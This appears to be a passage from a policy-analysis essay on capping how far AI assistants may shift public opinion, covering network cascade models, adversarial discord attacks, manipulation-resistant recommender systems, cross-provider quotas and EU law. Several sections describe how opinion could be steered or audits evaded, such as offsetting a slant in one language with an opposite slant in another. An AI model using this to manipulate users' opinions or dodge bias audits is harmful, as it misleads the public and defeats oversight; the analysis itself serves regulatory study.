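Perhaps the regulator could tighten the caps whenever a population seems close to tipping. *Cascading behavior of an extended Watts model on networks* (2021) gives this some support. Large cascades occur in a wider range of networks when the people who start them have more influence on their direct contacts, so limiting that influence should make large cascades rarer. But Grünter and colleagues' model shows that tightening the wrong kind of cap can backfire, so a regulator would first need to know whether a weaker message moves people less.

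It would also have to notice the threshold in time. In some models, a population close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which serves as a warning. The table shows this for a large crowd whose thresholds have a mean of 25%. The disturbance is a very small group of extra rioters who soon go home.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Share rioting | Share of the disturbance left after each round |
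|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 12 | 4% | 72% |
| 12.2 | 5.5% | 91% |
| 12.3 | nearly everyone | – |

A provider might see the same pattern as a rise in retention, with the effects of its exchanges fading more slowly than before. But testing for it is risky, because the test itself can tip the crowd. At a standard deviation of 12.2, briefly adding 2% more rioters would do so. At 12.3, the riot slows to about 0.1 percentage points of growth per round as it passes 6%, so an observer could easily conclude that it had stopped.

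In Watts's networks, a large cascade may come without warning. Near the upper limit, almost every small disturbance dies out, as it would in a stable network, until one spreads to nearly everyone. Events can also move a population towards its threshold faster than anyone can measure. After a reactor accident, for example, many people might become willing to protest within a day, while surveys and audits take weeks.

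Premise 4 therefore needs a further condition: either thresholds must vary enough to keep the gain finite, or the total influence the caps allow must be too small to push the population to a tipping point. A regulator may be able to check this for an issue that people have argued about openly for years. Checking is much harder for a new issue, or one that people avoid discussing, because nobody has yet seen how people respond when others begin to speak up.

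## Ways to divide the budget among users and exchanges

Premise 5 is that a regulator can divide and enforce the caps at an acceptable cost. Many sets of caps satisfy the same population bound, so the regulator has to choose among them. It could give every user the same cap, or give lower caps to people who influence many others. It could also limit only the average lean of all exchanges on a topic, or tighten the caps whenever opinions start to drift.

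The earlier five-person star, a hub with four followers, is small enough to compare some of these designs exactly. Suppose the population bound lets the mean opinion move by 0.5 points out of 100, and each cap limits the total one-off shift in a person's innate opinion. A person's reach is how far the mean moves when their innate opinion shifts by one point. As calculated earlier, this is 0.467 points for the hub and 0.133 for each follower.

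### The same cap for everyone

Since the five reaches add up to 1, a cap of 0.5 points for everyone keeps the mean within the bound, even if the system pushes all five people in the same direction. The reaches add up to 1 in any network where everyone has some stubbornness, so the regulator doesn't need to know who influences whom. An equal cap also stops anyone's final opinion from moving by more than 0.5 points.

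An equal cap has the drawback of being lower than it has to be for most people. In a star network with a million followers, the hub has a reach of 0.444, so an equal cap sets aside 44% of the permitted shift for one person. If the system never influenced the hub, everyone else's cap could rise from 0.5 to 0.9 points.

### Caps weighted by reach

A more flexible rule gives each person i their own cap u_i. If q_i is that person's reach and B is the population bound, the caps have to satisfy

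q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + … + q_N u_N ≤ B

In the five-person star, this becomes 0.467 × (hub's cap) + 0.133 × (sum of the followers' caps) ≤ 0.5. Lowering the hub's cap by one point frees 3.5 points to share among the followers. The table compares three divisions that satisfy the rule. In the middle row, each person can move the mean by 0.1 points.

| Division | Hub's cap | Each follower's cap | Largest shift in the mean | Largest shift if the hub's reach is really 0.175 |
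|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal effect on the mean | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Nothing for the hub | 0 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

Weighted caps allow more total influence without moving individuals much further. In the middle row, a follower's cap is 0.75 points, but their final opinion can move by at most 0.51 because the hub has moved less and holds the followers back.

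The last column shows what happens if the regulator gets the reaches wrong. If the hub's stubbornness were 0.05 instead of 0.2, a difference few surveys could detect, its reach would be 0.175. The followers would then have more reach than the regulator thought, and their high caps would let the mean move too far. Equal caps don't have this problem. With unequal caps, the damage is limited because the reaches still add up to 1, so the mean can never move further than the largest cap. A regulator who is unsure of the network could therefore let the caps vary somewhat but keep the largest one close to the bound.

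### Restricting well-connected people

Under weighted caps, an assistant might give a journalist with a million followers a shorter answer to a question about reactor safety than it gives a retired engineer with none, or leave out the most persuasive arguments. Yet followers often benefit most when people with large audiences, such as teachers, journalists and members of parliament, are well informed. In the star network with a million followers, a rule that gave everyone an equal effect on the mean would cap the hub at about a millionth of a point, which in practice would bar the hub from discussing the topic with the assistant.

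The rule restricts only the provider, so the journalist can still read and say anything. Its supporters can also argue that equal caps are unequal in another sense, because they let the provider affect society far more through some users than others. Both views treat people equally, but equal caps give everyone the same service, while the rule gives everyone the same weight in the population's opinion. The case for equal service seems stronger for private questions, where users want information for themselves.

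Weighted caps also require a map of who influences whom. The map would reveal friendships and political contacts, and anyone who wanted to manipulate the population could use it to choose targets. *When being Weak is Brave*, a paper on privacy in recommender systems, explains that ties between otherwise separate groups make recommendations more useful but can compromise the privacy of the people who connect the groups. These people would also be very important to a regulator calculating reach. Even if the provider kept the map secret, users might infer their own reach from how cautiously the assistant answered them. A campaigner's opponents could also surround her with fake followers so that her reach would look larger and the provider would lower her cap.

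The provider could avoid much of this by varying the cap only for public posts. When an assistant edits a public post, the audience size is usually public too, so the provider could apply a stricter cap to posts with larger audiences and keep equal caps for private conversations. Audience size is only a rough guide to reach, because it leaves out stubbornness and any influence beyond direct followers, but using it doesn't require a private social map.

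### A limit on directional bias

Another design lets the assistant move individual users further but requires the nudges on each topic to nearly cancel across users. If d_i is the total signed nudge that user i receives on that topic, the average of all the d_i must stay between −B and B. If everyone has the same reach, the change in mean opinion stays within the same bound.

This rule is much easier to check than a small cap on each exchange. If the slant of individual answers has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the average slant across a million independent answers has a standard error of 10/√1,000,000 = 0.01 points. The auditor still has to define a neutral answer and estimate how slant affects opinions, but random variation is no longer the main obstacle.

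The limit fails when people have different reach. In the five-person star, a system could push the hub up by four points and each follower down by one. The average nudge is zero, but the mean opinion rises by 0.467 × 4 − 0.533 = 1.33 points. The regulator could weight each nudge by the person's reach, but that would require the same map as weighted caps.

A provider could also comply by adding a second bias. If an audit found that its English answers favoured nuclear power, it could slant its French answers against nuclear power instead of correcting the English ones. The combined average would be zero, but opinion in each country would still move. The limit therefore has to apply separately to every population the regulator wants to protect. It also needs a cap on each user. With a cap of 5 points per user and a directional limit of 0.5, no user moves by more than 5 points and, if reach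 is equal, the mean moves by at most half a point.

### An attacker who wants discord

Some attackers don't care which side wins. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, studied an adversary who wants to make people disagree. They were thinking of information campaigns whose bots argued for both sides of an issue. Their model is the version of Friedkin-Johnsen that Chitra and Musco used, with symmetric links. Everyone starts with an innate opinion of 0, and the adversary changes the innate opinions subject to a fixed total budget R:

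s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N² ≤ R²

Opinions then spread through the network and settle. The adversary tries to maximize disagreement, measured as in Chitra and Musco's study.

Gaitonde and colleagues break each possible attack down into basic patterns, the eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian matrix. Each pattern has a number μ, its eigenvalue, which is higher the more sharply the pattern sets linked people against each other. Social influence shrinks a pattern to 1/(1 + μ) of its original size, so an attack that uses the whole budget on one pattern produces a disagreement of

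R² × μ / (1 + μ)²

Disagreement is largest when μ is 1, where it equals R²/4, and no network allows more than that. Sharper patterns mostly average out, and gentler ones produce disagreement between few linked people.

For example, suppose four people stand in a row and talk only to their neighbours, and the adversary has a budget of R = 10 points. If the links are weak, with a weight of 0.1, the most damaging attack pushes the four people by +2.7, −6.5, +6.5 and −2.7 points, so that neighbours disagree. If the links are strong, with a weight of 5, such differences would average out, so the most damaging attack is +6.5, +2.7, −2.7 and −6.5, which splits the row into two halves. In both cases the pushes add up to zero, as they do for the most damaging attack in any connected network, so a limit on directional bias would not restrict it. The adversary could instead use the same budget to push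 all four people up by 5 points, which would move the mean by 5 points and create no disagreement.

Equal caps limit this kind of attack. If nobody's innate opinion can move by more than u, the sum of the squared changes is at most N × u², and disagreement is at most N × u²/4. Gaitonde and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding an attack that produces at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the greatest disagreement possible under equal caps. A regulator who knew the network could use this method to estimate how much disagreement a given cap would permit.

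A single total for the whole population gives individuals much less protection. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute pushes, Gaitonde and colleagues prove that spending all of it on one person is an optimal strategy for the adversary. Under such a rule, a provider with ten million users and an average allowance of 0.25 points could move 50,000 people by 50 points each.

### Shielding some people more than others

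Gaitonde and colleagues then add a defender who can make some people harder to influence, for example by teaching them to recognize false news. The defender gives each person a weight w_i, and pushing that person by s_i now uses up w_i × s_i² of the adversary's budget. The weights must average 1, so shielding one person more means shielding others less. The defender chooses the weights first, knowing that the adversary will respond with the most damaging attack. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that convex optimization, a standard method, finds the best defence efficiently.

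With their method, the best defence for the five-person star with links of weight 1 protects each follower twice as much as the hub, with weights of 1.11 and 0.56. This reduces the greatest possible disagreement by 10%. When everyone is protected equally, the most damaging attack pushes the followers in opposite directions and leaves the hub alone, so the hub's protection is wasted.

In this version of the model, all five people have the same reach of 0.2, because the hub, which has four links, is less stubborn than the followers. A rule weighted by reach would therefore give everyone the same cap, while the best defence against discord would give people different caps. A regulator has to choose which measure to protect before deciding whom to protect, because caps that are best for the mean may be poor for polarization.

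The defence is also designed for a single network, but opinions may spread through one network while disagreement does harm in another. People may form their views online, for example, and then argue with relatives and colleagues. Gaitonde and colleagues show that the adversary typically becomes more powerful when the two networks differ, because online discussion no longer reduces differences of opinion between people who meet in person.

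### The influence limiter

Limiting individual contributions to a recommender system can provably limit the total damage. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, an algorithm that protects such a system against people who create fake accounts to promote their own products.

Suppose a website predicts how much Maria will like various films, based on other users' ratings. Each time someone rates a film, the prediction for Maria changes. If she later watches and rates the film herself, the website can calculate whether that person's rating made the prediction better or worse. The limiter keeps an account for each rater, as follows:

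1. A new rater starts with a very small allowance.
2. Before the rater's next rating takes effect, the system scales it down so that the harm it could do is no greater than the allowance.
3. When Maria rates the film, the system adds the rater's contribution to the allowance if the prediction improved, and subtracts it if the prediction got worse.

Raters earn influence by being right. Each rater starts with an allowance of D/n, where D is the total damage the website is willing to accept and n is the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand. No rater can ever do more than D/n of net damage, so n fake accounts can together do at most D. These limits hold whatever ratings the accounts give and however many honest raters there are.

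For example, if D is 10 units of prediction error and n is 1,000, each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An attacker could rate honestly until an account has earned another 0.5 units, then use all 0.51 to mislead Maria. But the account has already improved her predictions by 0.5, so the net damage is 0.01. To regain influence, the attacker would have to improve her predictions again.

The drawback is that the system ignores much of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information discarded from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/D). For example, if a good rater's allowance doubles with every useful rating, growing from 1/100 of full influence to full influence takes seven ratings. Growing from 1/10,000 takes 14, so protecting against 100 times as many fake accounts only doubles the loss.

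Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information proportional to log(n/D) from each genuine rater. An honest expert's first few ratings look much like lucky guesses, so a system that limits guessers must also limit experts. If attackers can create unlimited accounts, a safe system would have to discard everything that genuine raters contribute.

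The limiter's local limits add up to a global one, as premise 4 requires, but the limiter has two advantages that an influence budget lacks. First, Maria's own rating eventually shows whether a contribution was good. No later event shows what she ought to think about nuclear power or whether a favourable tone was right, though one can show whether a forecast of construction costs was. Second, the website computes the prediction itself, so it can scale a rating down exactly, while a provider cannot control how strongly an argument will affect a user.

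The limiter lets a reliable rater move Maria's predictions as far as they like, provided the predictions improve. A similar rule for AI systems would give more influence to accurate systems, so a trusted assistant could still shift the opinions of a whole population. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could use one rating to distort predictions made after later ratings, and they leave that problem for future work. Similarly, a nudge's immediate effect differs from the effect that spreads from it.

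### Cooperation without knowing who is honest

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) requires less evidence about each contribution. In its main example, users occasionally get the chance to do each other favours. When Alice helps Bob, she loses 1 unit and he gains slightly more on average. But Bob's gain is random and often zero, so other people can't tell whether Alice failed to help, Bob is lying, or they were both unlucky.

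Christiano's protocol decides which pairs of users should interact. It learns from the payoffs that users report and gradually adjusts a table of how much each pair should trust one another. The benchmark is the total that the honest users would have earned if they had known each other from the start and dealt only among themselves. If the average user has k interactions and ρ is the largest possible payoff from one of them, each dishonest user costs the honest ones at most about

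ρ × k^(2/3)

up to a constant factor. For 1,000 interactions this is about 100ρ, and for a million it is 10,000ρ, so the loss per interaction falls tenfold. The limit doesn't depend on how large the community is or how many of its members are dishonest, and it holds for every group of honest users at once. Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee a loss below about ρ × √k per dishonest user, because it takes that much experience to tell who is dishonest.

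Christiano first considered simple balances, where the system stops users who run out of credit. Manipulators could defeat many such systems by hoarding credit, which left honest users unable to deal with each other. He therefore made the accounts depend on the logarithm of a user's balance. Taking 0.01 units from someone with a balance of 1 counts as a loss of about 0.01, but taking it from someone with 0.1 counts as a loss of about 0.1. The penalty grows as the balance shrinks, but nobody is ever cut off. An influence account could work in a similar way, with the assistant becoming more cautious as a user approaches the limit instead of suddenly refusing to discuss the topic. It would still need a firm limit, since a population bound has to hold even when a user is willing to accept the penalty.

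The protocol relies on users knowing whether an interaction was good for them. This is doubtful when the assistant can persuade them, because a user whose opinion has shifted may be grateful to the assistant that shifted it. Christiano also assumes that the system can verify identities, and notes that following the protocol may not always be in honest users' interest.

### When a few users exhaust a shared budget

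A recent design comes closer to an influence budget because it limits what a platform shows. De Toni and colleagues proposed risk-controlling recommender systems in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). Users can press "Not Interested" on unwanted videos. The platform chooses a maximum share of unwanted videos and uses past feedback to set a filter that keeps the expected share below it.

*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack on the same approach by users who coordinate their flags. The guarantee still holds, but the group uses up a budget that everyone shares, so the system filters more strictly for all users. Suppose the platform allows 2% of videos to be unwanted, and 1% of users flag everything they see. These users account for one percentage point, which leaves one point for everyone else.

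De Toni and colleagues simulated such groups with data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform. A group of 1% of users, about 40 people, reduced a standard measure of recommendation quality for everyone else by up to 20%. The group had so much influence because ordinary users almost never press the button. The system replaced the filtered videos with ones people had already watched, which made up as much as 80% of their recommendations. However, the group couldn't suppress a chosen category of video, because the filter doesn't take category into account. Because the simulation used stored data, an attack on a live platform might work less well.

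A limit on a topic's directional bias is also a shared budget. A group of campaigners could repeatedly ask an assistant for the strongest case for nuclear power until they used up the topic's allowance. The provider would then have to make its answers to everyone else less favourable to nuclear power, even if those answers had been balanced.

De Toni and colleagues propose setting a separate filter for each user, based only on that user's feedback, so that the group can spoil only its own recommendations. In their simulations, this almost eliminated the repeated videos and still met the limit on unwanted ones. A cap on how much each user can contribute to the average protects an influence budget in the same way, so a provider that enforces a directional limit should also set such a cap.

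Excluding everyone who coordinates would go too far. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows that users who agree to rate a neglected item highly can improve recommendations for the minority who like it, with very little loss of overall accuracy. De Toni and colleagues note that a few people who press the button often in good faith could affect the shared filter much as attackers do.

### Caps that tighten when opinions drift

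All the limits so far require someone to predict the effect of influence in advance. With an adaptive cap, the provider instead starts with fairly generous caps, measures opinion regularly, and lowers the caps if opinion moves too far from the baseline. This can correct for a gain that turns out higher than expected, but only if the provider notices the drift early enough.

An adaptive cap, which the provider tightens when surveys show that opinion has shifted, works only alongside a fixed cap on how fast opinion can move. Suppose the mean may move by at most 0.5 points, the current caps let it move by 0.1 points a week, and a survey takes four weeks to produce results. By the time the provider learns that the mean has moved by 0.4 points, it may have moved by 0.8. The provider would have to tighten the caps as soon as a survey showed a shift of 0.1 points, and detecting a shift that small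 takes hundreds of thousands of participants. If the starting caps let the mean move by only 0.02 points a week, the provider could wait until a survey showed a shift of 0.42 points, less the survey's margin of error. The provider would also need a comparison group, so that it didn't tighten the caps when an outside event, such as a reactor accident, moved opinion.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses an adaptive rule that users apply to themselves. A "reactive" user clicks on recommendations with a certain probability. Whenever their opinion has moved further from their innate opinion than they are willing to accept, they divide that probability by a fixed number, such as two. Users are always influenced by their innate opinion and their friends, but the recommendation influences them only if they click.

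Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the platform always recommends content at 100. Users who click give a weight of 0.4 to their innate opinion, 0.4 to their friends' opinions and 0.2 to the recommendation. If everyone always clicks, opinions settle at 66.7. Suppose one user tolerates a shift of at most 8 points. The first click moves this user to 60, so they halve their probability of clicking, and they halve it again each time they exceed the limit.

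Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that under a persistent push like this one, the probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. The platform then no longer influences the user directly, but the user also gets nothing more from its recommendations. The rule has no way to raise the probability again. A provider that copied the rule would need to add one, because otherwise a single period of drift could restrict a topic permanently.

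The user's friends still click, and their opinions remain at 66.7. If the user gives equal weight to these friends and to an innate opinion of 50, the user's opinion settles at 58.3, slightly beyond the 8-point limit. This example assumes, as the proof does, that the user doesn't influence the others. Stopping all direct influence on the user has only halved the total shift. An adaptive cap on a single user therefore can't guarantee a limit on how far that user's opinion moves, and the provider would also have to tighten the friends' caps.

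### Learning who is easily influenced

Adaptive caps could also vary by person, with lower caps for people whose opinions are easy to move. Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues (2026), in *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics*, show what it takes to learn who those people are. They consider a planner with a limited budget who wants to move everyone towards a target opinion, for example to encourage sustainable consumption. The planner doesn't know each person's susceptibility, which is how far their opinion moves for a given amount of effort. Paul and colleagues point out that nobody can observe susceptibility directly and that people are poor judges of their own.

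One algorithm alternates between learning and steering. In the learning phase, the planner nudges people, compares their new opinions with its predictions, and corrects its estimates of how susceptible each person is. This works only while everyone is still away from the target, because nudging someone who is already there doesn't show how easily they move. In the steering phase, the planner uses the estimates to move people closer to the target. In simulations with the same budget, a planner given everyone's susceptibility from the start got closer to the target than one that had to learn it.

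A provider that wanted to protect susceptible users would have the same problem, because it can find out who is easily influenced only by influencing them. Small caps make this almost impossible. Suppose a user's yearly cap is 0.25 points and their answers to the same question vary by about 10 points from one occasion to the next. Even the average of 1,600 answers would have a standard error of 0.25 points, as large as the shift the provider is trying to measure. Paul and colleagues also assume that the planner knows the network and can observe everyone's opinion, for instance from clicks or surveys. A provider with this information would also be well equipped to steer susceptible users.

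Their results suggest a way to set caps without a list of who is easy to persuade. The planner can reach the target without knowing exactly how susceptible each person is, as long as it never pushes anyone harder than a cautious estimate of their susceptibility allows. A regulator can be similarly cautious by setting everyone's cap as if they were as susceptible as the most easily influenced user it considers plausible. If that user moves four times as far as the average person, an exchange at the cap will move the average person only a quarter as far as the budget allows, so the provider loses some freedom.

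## Enforcing a budget across companies and other sources of influence

The caps so far applied to one provider, but people who ask an assistant about nuclear power may also ask a rival assistant, read a search engine's AI summary and let a writing tool edit their posts. The other half of premise 5 is that a regulator can enforce the caps on all these companies at an acceptable cost. The population bound limited the effect of one AI system, so the regulator first has to restate it as a limit on the combined effect of all these systems.

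### Five providers, each within its budget

Suppose all AI systems together are allowed to move the mean opinion by at most 0.5 points out of 100 in a year. Each of five providers keeps to a yearly cap of 0.5 points per user, and the gain is 1. If everyone uses exactly one provider, the bound holds. In the table, however, many people use several providers, and every provider pushes its users towards nuclear power as far as its cap allows.

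| Provider | Share of the population using it | Shift in the mean from this provider |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.30 points |
| B | 40% | 0.20 points |
| C | 30% | 0.15 points |
| D | 20% | 0.10 points |
| E | 10% | 0.05 points |
| All five | – | 0.80 points |

An auditor examining any one of these companies would find that it had kept to its cap and moved the mean by much less than the bound. Each company is like one of Parfit's harmless torturers. The total shift in the mean is the cap multiplied by the number of providers the average person uses, which is 1.6 here. Someone who uses all five could move by 2.5 points.

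The overrun depends on the biases pointing the same way. If a coin toss decided the direction of each company's bias, the total would exceed 0.5 points in only 6 of the 32 possible combinations. But models from different developers tend to lean the same way, so a regulator can't count on their biases cancelling out.

It is also unclear what counts as one provider. Many apps run on a model that another company developed. If every app had its own budget, a developer could get ten budgets by licensing its model to ten apps. Counting all the apps' influence against the developer's budget avoids this, but an app's own instructions can add a slant that the developer never sees. The developer would therefore need the right to audit the companies that run the apps.

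### Quotas, shared accounts and reserves

The simplest remedy is to divide the bound equally, giving each of the five companies a cap of 0.1 points per user. This works however much their users overlap, and nobody needs to know which assistants each person uses. But the cap is five times stricter than necessary for a person who uses only one assistant, and a sixth company would reduce each company's cap to 0.083 points.

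With a survey of how many assistants people use, the regulator could set the cap at 0.5/1.6, or 0.31 points. That protects the mean, but someone who uses all five assistants could still move by about 1.6 points. Even the mean could move too far if people who use many assistants also have many followers.

A shared account protects individuals as well. All five companies would count their nudges against one account per person and topic, with a limit of 0.5 points. If provider A used 0.3 points by March, the others would have 0.2 left for the rest of the year. A company could exploit this by using up the allowance early so that its rivals couldn't discuss the topic.

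The greater difficulty is that the companies would have to recognize the same person on every service, even when that person uses an assistant without logging in. They would also need a record of which political subjects each person had discussed and which way their opinion had moved. EU data protection law treats information about political opinions as especially sensitive. Even if the companies shared only the remaining balance, one that found Maria's nuclear account nearly empty would learn that she had been discussing nuclear power elsewhere.

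Cryptography could remove part of this problem. An independent body could issue each person 50 digital tokens a year for each topic, and an assistant would have to collect one for every 0.01 points of estimated influence. The issuer could use blind signatures to sign tokens without seeing their serial numbers, so nobody could later connect a spent token with the person who received it. The issuer would still have to check identities to stop people from collecting two sets. Users would also have to accept that an assistant might stop discussing a topic because the user has run out of tokens.

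A regulator who wants to protect only the mean opinion doesn't need personal data. Each company would report its directional bias on a topic and the number of people who discuss it, and the regulator would add up the resulting shifts, with opposing shifts offsetting each other. If A, B and C in the table lean towards nuclear power and D and E lean against it, the total is exactly 0.5 points. But if D removes its bias, the total rises to 0.6 and the industry breaks the rule, even though no company has become more biased. A sensible version would therefore also limit each company's own bias, so that no company's compliance depended on a rival's bias.

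None of these remedies covers sources outside the scheme, such as foreign services and models that people run on their own computers. Eight of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The regulator could reserve part of the bound for these sources, for example 0.2 points, and divide the other 0.3 among the five companies. But the reserve wouldn't limit how much influence these sources have. If 4% of the population uses an unregulated assistant that moves its users by 5 points, that assistant alone exhausts the reserve.

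### What European law limits

Two EU laws contain the closest existing rules. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and a code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines.

| Provision | Level at which it works | Number for permitted influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | One system's effect on a person or group | None |
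| Code of practice, harmful manipulation | The provider, which assesses its own model's risks to society | None |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The provider, which assesses its own service's effects on society | None |

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, in the chapter *Prohibited AI Practices*, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet three conditions. The technique must seriously distort the behavior of "a person or a group of persons", or be meant to, by noticeably weakening their ability to make an informed choice. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely.

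The assistant in the nuclear example would probably be legal under this rule. Some of the 100,000 people it moved across the midpoint may vote differently, but its answers were accurate, and a slightly favourable tone hardly impairs anyone's ability to decide. *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, which explains the ban, describes significant harm mainly as serious damage to health or financial interests. It adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. If an ordinary advertisement is acceptable, an answer with a milder slant should be too.

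The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators extended the original proposal to groups and to unintended effects, so one could read the Act more broadly and argue that a slant too small to notice works below consciousness and harms a whole electorate. But the recital's examples of subliminal techniques are images and sounds that people cannot perceive, whereas users can read every word of an assistant's answer. Other techniques must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, even though the provider need not intend the harmful effect. The argument would be stronger against a company that found a slant in an audit and deliberately kept it.

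Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that small directional biases also escape the rest of the Act. Developers of general-purpose models have to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slant. The rules for high-risk systems cover AI intended to influence elections, and a tool for polishing posts is not intended to do that. Developers of the largest models must reduce "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues think a biased edit is unlikely to count as one, because it need not be illegal, false or discriminatory. Their description of the Act as not yet in force is out of date for the prohibitions, which have applied since 2 February 2025 according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025).

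The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives some support to a different view of systemic risk. Its category of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess this risk, decide whether it is acceptable and keep adding safeguards until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code also mentions potential harm to democratic processes. A developer whose tests showed that its model was shifting the opinions of millions of voters would find it hard to leave that out of its risk assessment. But an accidental slant is not obviously "strategic", and each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

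The code also covers few companies. It is voluntary, though the legal duties behind it are binding. The people who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have those duties. The Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Tsirtsis and colleagues found bias, needed about 7 × 10²³ by the usual rule of thumb, or a fourteenth of the threshold. A small model can slant a million posts as easily as a large one, so the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of its influence. Even for the largest models, the companies that signed the code were still discussing with the Commission how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

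The Digital Services Act instead applies its strictest duties based on audience size, to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. An assistant falls under these articles only if it is part of such a platform or search engine, or counts as one itself.

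Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat a slanted edit as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. The slant need not be false or misleading, and nobody has shown that it changes votes. But Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as proven ones, and its passage on civic discourse does not mention falsehood. The argument that a slanted edit is a systemic risk is therefore more convincing here than under the AI Act.

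The audit of Grok's explanations on X shows how the law might apply. The gap between Grok's support for pro-life and for pro-choice posts was about 24 percentage points. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the guideline responsible, which called for "challenging mainstream narratives". They tested only 78 posts, all from 2016, so the exact figure may not hold for current posts. Still, deleting one instruction would be a modest measure under Article 35. The law sets no numerical limit, so X couldn't use it to determine whether a gap of 5 points would also be too large.

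Enforcement is another weak point. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that platforms have withdrawn from a commitment to fund an independent body that would give researchers access to their data. But in 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act, including restricting researchers' access to data.

Neither law adds up the effects of several companies, so all five providers in the example could comply and still exceed the population bound together. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that none of the EU rules on this subject applies in all cases. The Digital Services Act does provide some of what a combined limit would need: mandatory independent audits, data access for approved researchers, and a yearly report on the main risks across platforms. Article 35 also allows the Commission to issue guidelines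 on particular risks. The Commission could use them to recommend a numerical limit on directional bias without a new law, though companies would not have to follow it.

### Rules that developers set for their own models

Some AI developers have written the same concern into their instructions for models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models notes that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and help people reason for themselves. By default, Claude should also not volunteer opinions on contested political questions, much as a doctor or bank clerk would not.

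OpenAI (2025) publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, the company promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a model should be objective by default and avoid steering users to further an agenda. Under the February 2025 edition, selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints counted as steering, so the rule would have covered an assistant that slanted its answers by choosing which true facts to include.

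Such rules address a concern about society through the model's behavior in each conversation. The developer considers what would happen if the model gave a certain kind of answer to all its users, chooses the kind with acceptable results, and trains the model to give it. Anthropic's constitution recommends that Claude do something similar with requests that might be harmful, by imagining the whole range of people who could be sending the same message. The model doesn't need to keep a running total or estimate the gain, because the rule aims for zero directional bias however many people use the model.

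Anthropic wants Claude itself to consider its effect on society. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, by contrast, argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality at a very broad level. OpenAI therefore keeps some of the responsibility itself, for example by promising never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. That promise covers products such as ChatGPT, but not every app that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

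Rules of this kind work well when there are several providers. If all five companies kept their directional bias close to zero, the total would also be close to zero, and nobody would have to track users or divide a quota. But a model can follow the rule as its developer understands it and still be biased. The models in the editing experiments had instructions to preserve the meaning of each post, yet most of their edits leaned to one side. If developers share the same idea of what is neutral, their errors will add up.

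Developers can also change their rules whenever they like. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports another on 29 October that adjusted the models' default behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of the Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. A regulator could use these rules to decide what to test, but would still need a limit on how much bias is allowed and an independent auditor to check that models stay within it.

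### Would caps help the wrong people?

Opponents of influence budgets can argue that caps would suppress useful persuasion. Suppose a foreign campaign spreads false claims about a reactor leak and lowers opinion by 2 points among 40% of the population, so the mean falls by 0.8 points. Without caps, these people ask their assistants about the leak, and accurate answers restore 1.5 points each, which leaves the mean 0.2 points lower than before the campaign. With a cap of 0.5 points per user, the mean ends up 0.6 points lower.

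The uncapped assistants would even break the population bound. The campaign is not part of the AI system, so the baseline includes the damage it did. The corrections move the mean 0.6 points away from that baseline. The cap would limit those corrections and so preserve the effects of a lie.

The best reply is to count only influence beyond that of a fair answer, as discussed for single exchanges. An assistant that corrected the story about the leak would then use none of its budget, but one that also praised nuclear power would use some of it. This works for claims that inspectors can check. It works less well for whether nuclear power is worth its cost, because a regulator's idea of a fair answer to that question might itself be slanted.

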